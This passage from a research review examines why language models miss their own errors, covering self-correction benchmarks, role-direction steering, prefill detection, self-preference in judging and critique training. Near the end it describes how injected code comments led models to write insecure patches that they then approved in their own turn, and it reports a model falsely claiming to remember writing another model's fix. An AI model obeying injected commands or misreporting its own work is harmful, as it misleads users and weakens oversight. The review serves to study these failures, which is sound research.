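Every reply in the benchmark contains a mistake, so we can't tell whether "Wait" improved the models' judgement of their own work or only made them more likely to change their answers. Lee's question "Are you sure?" led models to give up some right answers as well as wrong ones, and "Wait" could do the same.

If polished examples cause the blind spot, examples that include corrections should reduce it. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, over 98% of which were not about mathematics. The average blind spot fell by 76.0%.

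| | Corrected in the user's message | Corrected in its own reply | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 79.7% → 67.8% | 13.6% → 61.9% | 0.83 → 0.09 |
| School mathematics | 65.2% → 55.6% | 1.9% → 36.3% | 0.97 → 0.35 |
| Harder mathematics | 18.1% → 29.5% | 2.0% → 23.2% | 0.89 → 0.21 |

Most of the improvement is real, because Llama corrected far more mistakes in its own replies. But on two of the three sets, it also became worse at correcting users, which shrinks the blind spot without making the model better at checking itself. If it had still corrected 65.2% of users' school mathematics errors, its blind spot on that set would be 0.44 instead of 0.35.

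Llama improved in mathematics after training on other subjects, which suggests that it learned a general habit of correcting itself. Tsui attributes much of the improvement to the corrections in the traces. Llama may also have learned a related skill from solutions that rule out the wrong options in a multiple-choice question one by one.

Models with much more training of this kind have little or no blind spot. DeepSeek fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.3 70B on 600,000 reasoning traces. This version corrected 91.6% of school mathematics errors in its own reply and 88.9% of those in the user's message, so its blind spot was slightly negative.

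The Qwen3 models are useful to compare because users can switch their reasoning on and off. Averaged over the three sets, Qwen3-32B corrected 4.5% of the mistakes in its own reply with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on. With reasoning off and "Wait" added, it corrected 79.3%. The weights are the same each time, so the model has the ability to correct itself in both modes but has learned to use it in only one. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the 64.5% average isn't an estimate for them.

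### Changing the role inside the model

Tsui also looked for the blind spot in the models' activations. For each mistake $i$, let $h_i$ be the activations at the mistake's last token. The average difference between the two versions of the test is

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{own reply}} - h_i^{\text{user's message}}\right).$$

Tsui calls $d$ the conversational-role direction. Subtracting a multiple of $d$ from the activations while the model reads a mistake in its own reply moves them toward what they would be if the user had made the mistake. The words and labels in the prompt stay the same, so if the model then corrects more mistakes, its internal representation of the role must affect whether it corrects itself.

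The table shows the share of school mathematics errors that two small models corrected in their own replies. As a control, Tsui also subtracted a random direction of the same size.

| | No change | Subtracting 3*d* | Subtracting 5*d* | Random direction, same size as 3*d* | Error in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 25.8% | 31.4% | 1.9% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0% | 31.4% | 60.8% | 19.1% | 89.5% |

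The direction came from the school mathematics problems but also helped both models with the harder problems and Llama with the trivial questions, so it doesn't seem to depend on particular questions. When Tsui subtracted 5*d*, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the mistake, as if it were responding to somebody else's message.

Even with the strongest change, both models corrected themselves much less often than they corrected users. Some of the gap may depend on the position of the mistake or on features that a single direction at a single layer doesn't capture. "Wait" seems to work in another way, since it moved the activations along this direction by less than a tenth of *d* but led to many more corrections than subtracting three times *d*. So a model can start checking itself without first treating its words as someone else's.

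Chen and colleagues instead changed the role in the prompt. They placed wrong claims in a model's reasoning and included the same request to check the work in every condition. In 10 of 12 pairings of model and task, repeating the claim under at least one outside label significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected it, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B rejected none of 30 wrong arithmetic claims in its own reasoning, but it rejected 60% when a user repeated them and 87% when they were repeated under a memory label.

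A tool label raised Llama's rate only to 3%. A larger increase would be expected if suspicion followed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks tool output lowest. But the tool in this test was a calculator, which is a good source for arithmetic even though it has no authority to give instructions.

The size of these effects is partly due to the experimental design. With an outside label, the prompt repeats the wrong claim in a separate message, whereas without one the claim appears only once, somewhere in the reasoning, and the model has to find it. When Chen and colleagues marked off the repeated claim with brackets or tags that didn't name a source, they found that the boundary and the role label each contributed to the effect. Some of the benefit therefore comes from pointing the model to the claim.

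The models also often reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake. Relabelling made them mention it more often but did not improve their final answers. Tsui's blind spot concerns final answers, so the two experiments measure different failures. A user who reads only the final answer would care more about Tsui's, while someone who reuses the model's working would care about both. gpt-oss-20B, the only model in Chen and colleagues' test that OpenAI had trained to reason, already rejected 77% of the claims in its own reasoning, and no label significantly increased that.

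### Mistakes nobody planted

All these results come from planted mistakes. When a user presented the models' own mistakes, the models caught far fewer, between 4.3% and 10.8%. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, corrected 89.5% of planted errors in school mathematics when they came from the user, but only 6.4% of its own errors in a separate mathematics test.

That test includes very difficult competition problems, but even without the two hardest groups of problems, Qwen caught only 12.5% of its own errors. The likely explanation is that planted errors are in problems a model can solve, while most of its own errors are in problems it can't. For small models like these, which all had 7 or 8 billion weights, telling the model that its words came from a user would fix only a few of its real mistakes.

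Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the mistakes that a model had the knowledge to catch. This is reasonable, but a model that sees a problem again in a different prompt will sometimes get it right by luck, without noticing its earlier mistake. Comparing these results with those from asking the same question again would show how many of the corrections came from examining the mistake.

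### Rating finished work

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) also examines real mistakes. Models wrote patches for reported bugs in real software, then rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests showed which patches worked. The researchers chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that many of the patches would be plausible but broken.

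They compared the ratings using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the ratings for each group follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC converts to d-prime as $d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(\text{AUROC})$. The last column uses this formula and is approximate.

| Where the model saw its patch | AUROC | d-prime |
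|---|---|---|
| In the user's message, in a new conversation | 0.99 | 3.3 |
| In an earlier reply of its own | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| In the same reply as the rating | 0.89 | 1.7 |

The models were worse at telling working patches from broken ones when the patches were their own. GPT-5's ratings of its own broken patches rose more than its ratings of its working ones, which brought the two groups closer together. If all the ratings had risen equally, AUROC would have stayed the same, because working patches would still have ranked above broken ones as often.

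The prompt format alone doesn't explain the drop. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even with the patch placed in Claude's own turn. Across pairs of models, the format mattered most when the model rating the patch had also written it. A developer who tests a model's self-checking on a fixed collection of other models' patches would therefore conclude that it is nearly perfect, and would then rely on it to check its own work, which it judges less well. Tests that use planted errors raise the same concern.

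GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so training a model to correct itself as it works doesn't guarantee that it will judge the finished work impartially. Still, with an AUROC of 0.89, these models were much better than chance at recognising their own broken code.

Simply telling a model that it wrote something has little effect. Khullar and colleagues tested this by asking models to rate the security of identical insecure patches, always shown in the user's message. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patch to that model, to another model or to nobody.

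*Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, November 2026), a much broader study, found the same. It gave models proposed answers and labeled identical text as either the model's own or another assistant's. Across 40 versions of various models, an answer scored 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as the model's own (95% interval 0.058 to 0.157). The effect is probably real but very small.

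The slightly higher ratings didn't make models less willing to correct mistakes. In the matched comparison, all 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels, so it couldn't reveal a difference. A second test, on 60 public reasoning questions, is more informative. For wrong proposed answers, the models' final accuracy was 0.11 percentage points higher when the prompt said the answer was their own, with an interval of −1.25 to 1.45. In two further groups of models, the differences were 1.48 and 0.21 points in the same direction, and the intervals again included zero.

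### Attached to an answer until someone objects

Kumaran and colleagues measured how a model's confidence changes when it sees its own first answer. They calculated Gemma 3 12B's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two possible latitudes, adjusted to match how often it was right. They then compared its confidence after it received the advice with that of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The table shows the average difference, which is positive when the model was overconfident in its first answer.

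| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Supports the first answer | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Opposes the first answer | −0.30 | +0.09 |

With no advice, Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right when its first answer was hidden and 0.21 too high when the answer was shown. The answer added no new evidence, because it came from knowledge still in the model. Gemma's confidence seems to have risen just because Gemma had chosen the answer, an effect called choice-supportive bias in people.

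Its confidence collapsed when the advice was against it. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. An ideal reasoner would then be

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 63\%$$

sure, and would keep the answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma changed its confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have in response to opposing advice, on average. A shift that large would bring the model in this example down to about 37%, and it would switch. Gemma hardly overreacted at all to advice that agreed with it, so it wasn't simply too impressed by the adviser.

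When Gemma could see its first answer and the advice opposed it, these two biases partly cancelled out, leaving the model only slightly overconfident. It switched in 39% of these cases, compared with 85% when its first answer was hidden. A model that seems to weigh criticism sensibly, with only a modest average error, may therefore still favor its own answer too much and give opposing advice too much weight.

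Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma was only copying its earlier answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but its own right answer only 8.8%. So Gemma can find a planted mistake in its own earlier turn when asked for a final answer, at least on a very easy question. Tsui made no such request, which may be why so many of the models in that study left equally obvious mistakes uncorrected.

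In another version, the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. Seeing the answer then no longer made Gemma less likely to switch. It switched in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, a difference that was not significant.

This seems to conflict with the finding that stated authorship barely matters. One possible explanation is that a statement about authorship isn't enough to make a model stick to an answer, but can make it stop sticking to one. The type of question may also matter. Gemma couldn't work out a city's latitude, so it had little to judge the answer by except who had chosen it, whereas a model can inspect a patch or solve a reasoning problem again. No one has yet tested these explanations against each other.

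### Would a new conversation or a different model do better?

If a model judges its own work too kindly because the work is in its own turn, the obvious remedy is to move it to a new conversation. The evidence that this helps is mixed. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that models found errors better in a fresh session that contained only the finished work than in the session that produced it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalyses the data, which cover 30 pieces of work with 150 known errors. The original comparison used only the first of several runs. With all the runs included, the F1 score was 28.6% in the fresh session and 27.1% in the original session, a difference that was not statistically significant. F1 combines the share of errors a reviewer finds with the share of its reports that are correct.

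Both scores are low, so the reviewers missed most of the errors, raised many false alarms, or both. Moving the work to another conversation can't help much if the model doesn't recognise the errors there either. A second round of review made the results worse, and false alarms rose by 62%.

A model with different weaknesses might check an answer better than the model that wrote it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 open models on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to social science. Each model judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. Self-verification here means judging one's own finished answer as a separate task. The models saw every solution in a new prompt, so its position in the conversation did not set a model's own work apart.

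The researchers measured how much a checker improves a solver that keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. If $a$ is the share of the solver's answers that are right, and the checker accepts a share $H$ of right answers and $F$ of wrong ones, the gain in accuracy is

$$\frac{aH}{aH + (1-a)F} - a.$$

If a solver is right 60% of the time and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, checking raises accuracy by about 22 percentage points. The gain falls to about 9 points if the checker accepts 60% of wrong answers, and to zero if it accepts 90% of them.

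Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Models that solved more problems also accepted more of their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues found that training Qwen models to reason made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers but better at checking other families' work. Models were also more likely to accept a wrong solution if it resembled what they would have written.

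This pattern could arise without favouritism. A strong model makes its remaining mistakes mostly on hard problems, where they are difficult for anyone to spot, while the other families' solutions include easier mistakes by weaker models. The strong model may also have caught its easy mistakes while writing the solution. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1% to 2% of the solutions by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model checks its work as it goes, it has already missed the errors that remain, and a second check with the same knowledge will often miss them too.

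Models can check their own answers well on some kinds of questions. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asked five small models whether their own multiple-choice answers were right. On difficult science questions, Qwen2.5 7B's verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.56 for a measure based on the average probability of each answer's words. On questions designed to attract common misconceptions, its AUROC was only 0.67, and a small DeepSeek reasoning model did no better than chance. A model that has learned a misconception will probably repeat it when asked to check its answer.

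A model can miss its own mistakes for two reasons. It may not check its own text as hard as it checks other people's, and a word, a request to check or training on corrections can change that. Or it may check just as hard and still find nothing wrong, in which case it needs better knowledge or a different checker.

The ordinary models in Tsui's experiments were already good at correcting users' mistakes but not their own. Training on injected commands would presumably make them even better at correcting users. If a model learned from it to correct 95% of users' mistakes instead of 88%, but still corrected only 18% of its own, its blind spot would grow slightly even though it had not become worse at anything. Training a model to distinguish roles more sharply might even make it question text under its own label less, though nobody seems to have tested this.

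## How does a model tell its own text from someone else's?

Training against injected commands teaches a model to be wary of text that somebody else wrote. The model can become wary of its own text only if it doesn't separate text by author, or does so wrongly. Ye and colleagues found that style can outweigh role labels in how a model represents who is speaking, even though the labels should make authorship easy to tell. So what a model learns to distrust may depend on which cues it uses to recognise its own text.

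### More confidence in its own words

Before writing each token, a model gives every possible token a probability. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_w p_w \ln p_w,$$

where $p_w$ is the probability of token $w$. It is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 (in units called nats) when it is evenly torn between two tokens.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Unusually predictable text from one model wouldn't explain this, because all five readers should then have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. In Llama 3.1 70B, the effect occurred even when the answers appeared in the user's message, though entropy fell further when they appeared in the assistant's turn.

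G. and Lindsey report that a model's entropy is a third to a quarter as high on its own text as on other text, but the gap depends on the model's size. It was essentially zero in models with about 2 billion weights and 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion.

A model seems to start treating its own text differently from other text during the training that follows the initial stage. The developers of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, released copies from several stages of its training, and the first copy showed no such difference. Supervised fine-tuning produced one, but only in the assistant's turn. Direct preference optimisation, which some defences against prompt injection also use, extended it to text in other positions, and reinforcement learning increased it. So the difference can develop without anyone training the model to recognise its own text.

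### Real mistakes are unsurprising

A model could show this effect without representing authorship at all. The surprise of a token is $S = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it beforehand. When a model samples from its own predictions, its average surprise at each step equals its entropy, so its own text seldom surprises it. G. and Lindsey found that surprising tokens raise the entropy of the next prediction and unsurprising ones lower it, roughly according to

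$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta.$$

The sensitivity $a$ was similar in every setting, but $\beta$ was near zero on web text and strongly negative in a chat. In a chat, entropy therefore fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. However, the chat measurements all came from the first token of a reply, which may narrow down what follows more than a token in the middle of a web page does. Llama's activations also contained a pattern that tracked surprise. Pushing the activations towards high surprise raised entropy, so the pattern probably helps cause the changes in entropy.

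This is a problem for self-correction, although G. and Lindsey did not study mistakes. If a model writes a wrong date to which it gave a probability of 60%, the surprise is 0.51 nats. If an experimenter plants a wrong date to which the model gave 0.1%, the surprise is 6.9 nats. A check that responds to surprise would react strongly to the planted error and hardly at all to the model's own, so it would do very well on any test that used only planted errors.

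High predictability isn't a reliable sign of authorship either. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that summaries written by people tended to be more predictable to Ministral 3 8B than its own when it couldn't see the original prompt.

### Asking a model whether it wrote something

G. and Lindsey also asked Llama directly whether someone had prefilled its answer. They gave it a request such as "Think of a food", began its reply with words such as "Haggis is", and let it finish before asking. Even when a request leaves the choice open, a trained model largely settles on a topic before writing its first token. On five topics chosen because short prefills reliably triggered detection, Llama gave the correct verdict a probability of 56% to 99%.

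A model stores a set of numbers for each earlier token and uses them as it writes. To find out what Llama was checking, the researchers replaced its numbers for "Think of a food" with those for a request to describe haggis, and left the reply unchanged. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell below 1% on four topics and to 16% on the fifth. The swap worked even when they made it after Llama had finished its answer, so Llama seems to compare its intention with its text only when it has to give a verdict. Swapping only the part that involved surprise had no effect, which suggests that explicit detection and the drop in entropy use different mechanisms.

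A real mistake could also pass this check, because a wrong answer can match what the model intended to write.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They kept only questions that the model answered consistently across seven wordings. They then had the same model write an argument for the option it didn't prefer, inserted the argument into a new conversation as the model's own words, and asked the model whether it had written everything itself. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.5 detected the insertion.

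| Where the inserted text stood | Ordinary insertion | Insertion modelled on five of Opus's real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 6% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 0% |
| An earlier turn | 9% | 0% |

Opus never denied writing an unaltered reply. Its detection rates are low partly because it had to answer immediately, and with a more helpful prompt it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. Only three other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, did better than chance, and four scored close to zero. Sonnet detected 89% of the insertions in its reasoning, but only 4% of those modelled on its real answers.

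Style strongly affected detection by the Claude models. When GPT-4o-mini and other models reworded the inserted text without changing its argument, the odds of detection rose about fivefold for Opus, sixfold for Sonnet and 23-fold for Haiku. Gemini 3 Flash was unaffected. Some models that had seemed unable to detect insertions could do so when the style was strange enough. Gemma 3 27B classified 96% of insertions rewritten in a cutesy internet dialect as not its own, though DeepSeek V3 did so for only 7.5%.

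### Disagreeing without disowning

A model can reject inserted text without recognising it as inserted. When text was inserted into its reasoning, Opus returned to its usual preference in 49% of cases, and in about half of those it still said it had written everything. Rewording had no consistent effect on this, but for all eight models it mattered whether the text contradicted their usual preference.

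On questions about ethics and AI safety, Opus rejected 87% of the opposing positions inserted into its reasoning, even though its ability to detect the insertions fell almost to chance. It often called the inserted position its own mistake, for example by saying it had been overthinking. This is close to what self-correction requires, because Opus rejected a statement it had treated as its own. Developers therefore don't have to make a model see its words as someone else's before it will question them.

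But Opus had a firm view that the inserted text contradicted. Wang and colleagues found that Opus went back to its own preference less often when that preference was less consistent. A model that gets a date wrong may have no firm view to return to, or its firm view may be the wrong date.

### Good work, hidden tags and other misleading cues

Models also infer authorship from things that have little to do with who wrote the text. Wang and colleagues showed six models complete records of conversations and of work on software bugs, some their own and some by other models. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of how often a model correctly identifies its own work and how often it correctly identifies work as someone else's, so guessing gives 50%. With the same wording of the question, Opus 4.5 scored 80% on the bug fixes and 52% on the conversations, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% on the bug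 fixes and 74% on the conversations. If the models had a general ability to recognize their own work, their scores should not depend so much on the material.

Success was one misleading cue. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim a bug fix as their own if it had worked. After reading a successful fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini claimed to have written it and said it remembered "the whole thinking process". Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite error and disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

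Another was an accident of the testing software. When it reloaded GPT-5.2's messages, it added tags that people reading the transcripts couldn't see, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited these tags as evidence that it hadn't written the text. In the conversations, Opus's attribution rate was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. In the bug fixes, the rate rose from 43% to 51% when the tags were removed, though with only 47 records this could be chance.

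St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found a similar preference for good work across up to 21 models. They measured each model's strength using ratings based on people's votes for the better of two answers. Models recognised their own text easily when the alternative came from a much weaker model, but often did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. When choosing between two texts, models that more often called their own text better also more often identified it as theirs. Differences in this preference accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in recognition, depending on the type of text.

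Most models still did somewhat better than chance against equally rated rivals, so quality doesn't fully explain how they recognize their own text. But recognition was weakest when a model had to judge a single text placed in its own turn, as it would when checking its own reply. In that setting, every model was within five percentage points of chance after adjusting for the difference in ratings.

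The bias towards good work could occasionally help, because a model that assumes failed work is someone else's would apply a general distrust of other people's text to its own failures too. But the model would first have to notice the failure, for instance when a test fails, and by then it would hardly need the distrust.

### When nobody asks

All these tests involve asking a model about authorship, which users seldom do. Wang and colleagues gave 14 models conversations in which they had replaced one assistant turn, and asked them only to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever wrote that the text wasn't theirs, and only rarely. But when asked to rate how likely it was that someone had replaced a turn, Opus 4.6 separated replaced turns from original ones with an AUROC of 0.80.

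Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, altered the replies of 19 open models as they wrote them. Whenever a model wrote "the" while answering a simple factual question, software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from there. Each model went through 10,100 trials.

Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies included a remark that a word was out of place, and between 12% and 48% still contained the right answer. Most replies were incoherent or fixated on the odd word. In fewer than 0.1% of replies, the model said that a word had changed into another. When models commented, they usually offered an innocent explanation, such as a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question. After one swap, Qwen2.5 72B apologised for writing "Rowboat" and said what it had meant to write.

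The test makes the problem unusually hard to explain, because the software also altered the word "the" in most attempts to discuss it. The test also included no leading models. Still, it shows that models tend to take responsibility for strange text in their own turn, as Opus did with inserted opinions.

The models' later predictions changed whether or not they commented on the swapped word. Average surprise after a swap was higher than in an untouched answer for all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats. The size of the rise didn't predict how often a model commented. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise and remarked on the odd word in 13% of replies, while Qwen2.5 14B had a rise of only 0.18 nats and remarked on it in 46%. The rise may mean only that text is harder to predict after a nonsense word, so it isn't evidence that the models detected interference without saying so.

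### A mathematical account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to explain why writing a token would stop a model from detecting the error in it. They describe the model's internal state at step $t$ as the previous state plus an update, $h_t = h_{t-1} + f(h_{t-1}, x_{<t})$, where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. A small disturbance to the state is then multiplied at each step by a matrix $J_t$, and over $T$ steps by the product of these matrices:

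$$J_t = I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{t-1}}, \qquad F_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} J_t.$$

The spectral radius $\rho$ of $F_T$ is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If $F_T$ acts repeatedly, all disturbances die out when $\rho$ is below 1, and at least one kind of disturbance persists or grows when $\rho$ is 1 or more.

Petrova and Vejsiu treat a model's own error as such a disturbance. If $\rho \geq 1$, they argue, the error persists and shifts later predictions towards the wrong continuation, until the model is at least as confident in it as in the right one. If $\rho < 1$, the error fades and the model can revise it. An error in the user's message instead enters as a fixed token, which the model can check against an undisturbed context. They conclude that the blind spot occurs exactly when $\rho \geq 1$. The proof assumes that the update is smooth, that no $J_t$ can stretch a disturbance without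 limit, and that $F_T$ has a single largest eigenvalue.

The proof has three serious problems. First, it assumes the difference it is meant to explain by treating outside errors as tokens and the model's own errors as disturbances to its state. A model reads its own earlier words as tokens too, and Tsui's benchmark inserts both kinds of error as text. Second, the equation for $h_t$ doesn't describe how these models move from one token to the next. The state builds up layer by layer within a token, then starts again from the next token and draws on the earlier ones through attention. Third, even if a disturbance fades, the error isn't corrected, because the wrong word is still in the text.

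The tests are also weak. Petrova and Vejsiu report $\rho$ above 1 for two models with ordinary fine-tuning, which had blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%, and below 1 for two reasoning models, which had blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%. These results fit both the theory and Tsui's simpler explanation that reasoning models have seen more examples of correction. The reported 3.2% prediction error comes from a straight line fitted to the data, whereas the theorem predicts only whether a blind spot exists. They also report an uncorrected blind spot of 64.5% across the four models in their main results, although the individual rates average 35.7%.

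The theory's account of why "Wait" helps contradicts itself. It states that a word triggers correction if its relative effect on the model's state, $\kappa$, is large enough:

$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

But the derivation gives the opposite inequality. The theory predicts a blind spot when $\rho$ is 1 or more, and the right-hand side is then zero or negative, so any word with an effect would work. Petrova and Vejsiu match the formula to the result for "Wait" by setting $\rho$ to 0.95, where the theory predicts no blind spot to remove. A model's earlier words may well bias the predictions it needs to judge them, but this paper doesn't establish how.

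### What learned distrust would miss

If models recognise authorship by style and position, training them to distrust one kind of text may not make them distrust another. Injected commands usually appear in tool output and read like instructions from a stranger. A model's own mistake appears in its own turn, in its own style, and is usually text the model was likely to produce. Training could therefore make a model distrust every cue that marks an injected command without changing how it treats its own mistakes.

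The gap could matter even for security. Khullar and colleagues had models write software patches after reading comments that told them to add insecure code, and kept the patches in which the model had obeyed. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared in the model's own turn as when it came from a user. Once a model has obeyed an injected command, the effects are in text it wrote itself, and its distrust of outside text may no longer apply.

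Training models to recognise their own text could make them favour it more. St. Amand and colleagues trained three small models to identify their own text, and the models also became more likely to call it the better of two texts, typically by 25 percentage points. When they trained gpt-oss-20B to identify a Qwen model's writing as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher on average. But the effect on rankings was inconsistent, and one of the three models mostly ranked its own answers lower after learning to recognise them.

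A model can score text higher when told the text is its own, even if that is false. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, so that style couldn't affect the comparison. Without labels, the models showed no overall preference for their own selections after the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges for giving at least 81% of their ratings as one of two neighbouring scores. With labels, the models gave selections described as their own an average of about 4.9 out of 7, and those described as another model's about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them.

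That difference is about four times the one Satla and Nagaraj found for proposed answers. As with Gemma's latitudes, a judge can't work out which story ingredients are right, which may be why the label had a larger effect. Distrust tied to authorship may therefore affect judgments of taste more than judgments about errors that a model can verify.

To test how far learned distrust extends, researchers could write the same error in the model's usual style and in another model's, then place each version in the assistant's turn and in tool output. They would measure how often the model corrects the error in each case before and after training to resist injected commands, with correct statements as controls. If corrections increased only for the other model's style, or only in tool output, the training would have taught the model to use style or location as a cue. An increase in all four cases,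 without more rejections of correct statements, would be better evidence that the model had learned to check what it reads. The test would also need to include mistakes the model made on its own.

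## Does practice at judging others' work improve judgement of one's own?

Critique training teaches a model to find and describe faults in a given piece of work, which is much closer to checking its own work than learning to ignore injected commands is. If practice on other people's text ever improves a model's judgement of its own, critique training should have that effect.

Greater self-doubt is hard to distinguish from greater skill. A model that gets better at mathematics by practising criticism will make fewer mistakes and spot more of the mistakes it is shown, because it can now solve the problems. Neither change means that it has become more willing to question its own work. To test for that willingness, researchers have to compare models of equal skill, or count how often a model corrects its own mistakes and how often it introduces errors into its own correct work.

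### What critique training rewards

In the simplest version, the model receives a question $x$ and somebody's answer $y$, and supervised fine-tuning makes a good critique $c$ more probable:

$$\max_\theta \; \log p_\theta(c \mid x, y).$$

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) took 50,000 questions and answers from a collection based on educational websites and had GPT-4o critique each answer, then judge it right or wrong. For example, one answer claims that mitosis produces eggs and sperm, and the critique points out that meiosis does. GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct, so a model could not do well in training by objecting to everything. The researchers read 50 of the critiques and found inaccuracies in about one in five.

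They then gave the trained models six mathematics exams and asked only for answers, with no critique step. The table shows average accuracy.

| | Before training | Trained to imitate GPT-4o's answers | Trained to criticise given answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 20.3% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.4% | 36.8% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 37.8% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

The models trained only to critique solved more problems than models trained to solve them. The greater length of critiques compared with answers explains little of the difference, because Qwen2.5-Math still reached 55.2% when trained only on short critiques.

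This is good evidence of greater skill, but not of self-doubt. A critique of a wrong answer shows a tempting mistake and explains why it is wrong, so it may simply teach more than a correct solution does. Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math on critiques of its own answers, and it averaged 55.1%, slightly less than when it trained on critiques of answers from the original collection. If the improvement came from learning to question its own reasoning, critiques of its own answers should have worked at least as well. This is only weak evidence, though, because most of the gap comes from one exam.

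Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded criticism for its results instead. In their method, CTRL, a critic reads a program and writes feedback, and a second model, the programmer, uses the feedback to revise the program. If $y'$ is the first program, $y$ the revised one, and $R(y)$ is 1 when $y$ passes all its tests and 0 otherwise, training the critic $Q_\theta$ maximises

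$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim Q_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y')}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y', c)}\,[R(y)],$$

where $\pi$ is the programmer, whose weights stay fixed.

Both models started as Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. The researchers first had it write critiques with the test results in view, then fine-tuned the critic to write similar critiques without them. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the critic wrote several critiques of the same program. Each critique's reward was compared with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

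$$A_i = \frac{R(y_i) - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Critiques with a positive $A_i$ became more probable. If no critique could help fix a program, every reward in the group was the same, so the critic learned nothing from that program.

The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems. All figures are percentages of the whole set.

| Critic | Passed after revision | Repaired | Broken |
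|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| CTRL, supervised stage only | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| CTRL, both stages | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| CTRL, both stages, five rounds | 16.2% | 9.2% | 0.9% |

Few of the first programs worked, so the last column understates how often the programmer broke working ones. It broke 23% of its working programs with an untrained critic and 11% with the fully trained critic.

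The supervised stage made the critic better at telling working programs from failing ones, but it did not make the critic's advice better. Its feedback led the programmer to break 38% of the working programs.

CTRL's critic was trained on programs written by a copy of the model it started from, which makes the training somewhat like self-criticism. But the critic is separate from the model that writes the programs, and only the critic changes. The model that writes the programs is as likely as before to write a bug and continue without fixing it. To test whether the critic learned to doubt itself, researchers could have it write its own programs, then compare how often it repairs a bug in them with how often it repairs the same bug in programs it didn't write.

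### From other people's mistakes to one's own

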